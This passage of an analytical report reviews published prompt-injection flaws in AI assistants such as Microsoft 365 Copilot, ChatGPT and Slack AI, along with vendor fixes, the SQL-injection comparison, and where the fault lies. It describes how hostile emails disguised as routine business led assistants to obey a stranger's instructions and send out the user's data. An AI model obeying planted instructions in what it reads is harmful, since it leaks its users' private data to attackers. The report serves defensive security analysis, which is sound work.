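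ReLeak is the most informative case because its three attacks had a common cause. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains, Copilot could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Fixing that weakness would have stopped all three attacks at once. Microsoft instead fixed them on three dates over two months, which suggests that it blocked each route for leaking data separately. It may also have improved its filters, but not enough to make the separate fixes unnecessary.

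If a vendor closes one way out at a time, researchers should be able to come back with similar hostile text and a new way out, especially after the vendor adds a feature. If a vendor had cured the confusion between data and instructions, the old kind of email would fail whichever routes were still open. So far the first prediction has done better:

- OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, and Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September.
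- Microsoft finished repairing EchoLeak in May 2025. Rehberger reported the font attack that October, and Cato reported ReLeak the following summer.
- Microsoft fixed ChatMate in April 2026. By 20 August Cato had reported a different way to get data out of Copilot's code sandbox.

These sequences partly reflect where researchers chose to look. Radware and Cato's team went back to products they already knew how to attack, and a team that found nothing would have had little to publish. A vendor could provide better evidence by testing its current assistant on old and new hostile emails, with every route for sending data out simulated as open, and reporting how often the model followed the instructions in them.

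Attacks that put a prompt in a link are different because software can determine with certainty whether the user pressed Enter. This kind of flaw can be fixed completely, so another one in consumer Copilot would be hard to blame on the nature of language models.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In SQL injection, a database runs an attacker's input as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the two separately.

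Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025, David C called the comparison dangerous. A developer who believes it may look for a fix like the one for SQL injection, or buy a product sold as one, and then give the model powerful tools.

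He prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, which misuses its authority for someone else. An ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore assume that an attacker could direct any tool the model can use, and limit those tools with ordinary software. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

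Willison likes the idea that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges, a rule that came out of his online exchange with Baibhav Bista. It would have worked well in Slack AI, where the attacker couldn't read the victim's private channel, so a model with his post in its prompt couldn't have used that channel either. In Maya's case, though, the rule would stop the assistant from checking her calendar when a stranger asks to move a call. It also depends on knowing whose text the model is reading, which the software got wrong in the three link attacks.

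David C keeps the historical part of the comparison. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites used databases and few of those sites had protected themselves. Defaults improved after a decade of leaks. He warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

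### Model, integration or permissions

People who agree on the facts of these cases still disagree about where the main fault lies.

Willison locates the fault in the model, which can't take account of where text came from. This fits eleven of the fifteen flaws, in which the model obeyed someone other than the user. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's filter by presenting an instruction as routine business, and the same disguise worked for ReLeak a year later. Willison's view would be stronger if the same hostile text succeeded in products with quite different software, and Gray Swan's finding that attacks carry over between models suggests it might. If a model withstood adaptive attackers for a long time without outside safeguards, that would show that developers can fix the fault in the model itself.

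Others blame the integration, meaning the software that connects the model to data and tools. Ori Lahav of Rubrik, quoted by HeadTopics, said that a sandbox for AI is in principle the same as older kinds of containment, and that ChatMate succeeded because this sandbox exposed more than it needed to. In all fifteen flaws, the surrounding software gave the data a way out. In the four where the hostile prompt arrived as the user's own, even a model that perfectly separated users from strangers would have obeyed it. The best test would be to attack the same model in two products, one with strict limits on outgoing data and one without. The comparison of CaMeL with and without its policies is a small version of this, but it measured completed tasks more than leaks.

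The third candidate is the permissions that organisations set. None of the fifteen flaws depended on files that someone had shared too widely, because the assistants used access that their users were meant to have. Permissions explain the oversharing problem, and they largely determined how much the thieves could take through Drift and Vercel. In the Drift case, one attacker used the same kind of token against possibly hundreds of companies. If their settings differed, comparing what each company lost could show how much permissions mattered, but nobody has published such a comparison.

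The evidence supports putting most of the effort into the integration. Of the model, the integration and the permissions, only the integration failed in every demonstrated flaw, and a vendor can change it without waiting for better models. David C gives much the same advice although he blames the model, so the disagreement on this point is smaller than it looks. Permissions deserve more attention than the injection research suggests, because the confirmed thefts happened through them.

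### Gaps and biases in the record

Security companies found twelve of the fifteen flaws on their own, and two university researchers found a thirteenth with an employee of such a company. Rehberger published the other two. The companies sell protection against the kinds of attack they describe, so they gain from alarming names and from claims to be first. Varonis's article on CoSnitch, for instance, ends by offering a demonstration of its software. The flaws are real, since the assistants' vendors confirmed or fixed most of them, but the commercial interest probably affects which products get tested. Eight of the fifteen are in products called Copilot and four are in ChatGPT, which may reflect what corporate customers use more than which assistants are safest.

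CVE numbers skew the record further, because all six flaws in the table known to have one are Microsoft's. Microsoft promised in 2024 to publish numbers for critical cloud flaws, while the accounts of the flaws in Slack AI, Gemini and ChatGPT cite none. Someone who searched a CVE database for leaks from assistants might conclude that only Copilot had a problem.

Severity scores don't help much in comparing the cases either. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes the difference to user interaction, which only Microsoft counted. Microsoft has an interest in a low score, but its score seems more accurate because the victim had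 to click a link.

Vendors usually repair these products on their own servers, which is convenient for customers but leaves them nothing to examine. Researchers can compare old and new versions of installed software to see what changed and work out how long a fault had existed, but customers of an online assistant usually can't. The repair times in the table measure only part of the exposure, because each flaw also existed for an unknown time before anyone reported it.

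Some collections, including the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, list laboratory results alongside live failures, so a count of the monitor's entries would combine the two. The monitor's summaries are labelled "AI generated". OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* classes the fault in Copilot Chat as an incident with direct harm and cites unauthorised access to private emails, although the emails belonged to the users who received the summaries. The monitor also includes OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), about a flaw with no known victim. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) attributes CoSnitch to both Microsoft 365 Copilot and the consumer product, but Varonis names only the consumer product.

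### Does a rising count mean rising risk?

The table lists two demonstrated flaws published in 2024, four in 2025 and nine in 2026. There are several reasons to doubt that these counts reflect rapid growth.

The yearly counts depend partly on which date is used. Of the nine flaws published in 2026, researchers had reported four to the vendor in 2025 and had probably tested a fifth, Miggo's, by then. Counting flaws by when researchers found them gives two for 2024, nine to eleven for 2025 and two to four for 2026. The last two figures are ranges because the report dates for SearchLeak and the ChatGPT message board are not public. The 2026 figure will probably rise, because vendors take months to fix flaws and researchers usually wait for the fix before publishing.

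Willison's list, which covers chatbots and coding tools as well as office assistants, has nine entries for 2024 alone. So part of the apparent growth since then may come from mail and file assistants catching up with other products.

Nobody publishes how much testing it took to find the reported flaws. As an invented example, if testers find one flaw for every 200 hours of work, increasing testing from 400 hours a year to 1,800 raises the number of flaws found from two to nine, even if the products haven't changed. Using AI agents to write and run tests, as Cato did for ReLeak, could have this effect. Vendors also don't publish how many people use each feature or how many attacks their filters block, so outsiders can't calculate a user's chance of losing data.

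The published attacks have not become steadily easier to carry out. Both 2024 flaws required a click. Three of the four from 2025 needed only ordinary use, but only three of the nine from 2026 did.

The possible loss from one successful attack has grown. In the 2024 attack on Slack AI, the planted message could expose only what the user's question brought up, and the user then had to click a link. In ReLeak, an email could make Copilot look up anything the employee had permission to read, with no click needed. Lahav argues that access to data, exposure to outside content and links to the outside world are all still expanding. That seems right for the products in the table, which have gained connectors, memory and the ability to run code.

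It is not known whether attacks have become more likely. The lack of known victims is only limited reassurance, because the attacks leave few traces that a customer could find. SQL injection took more than a decade to peak after it was first described, and Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection only in 2023, so these attacks may still become more common.
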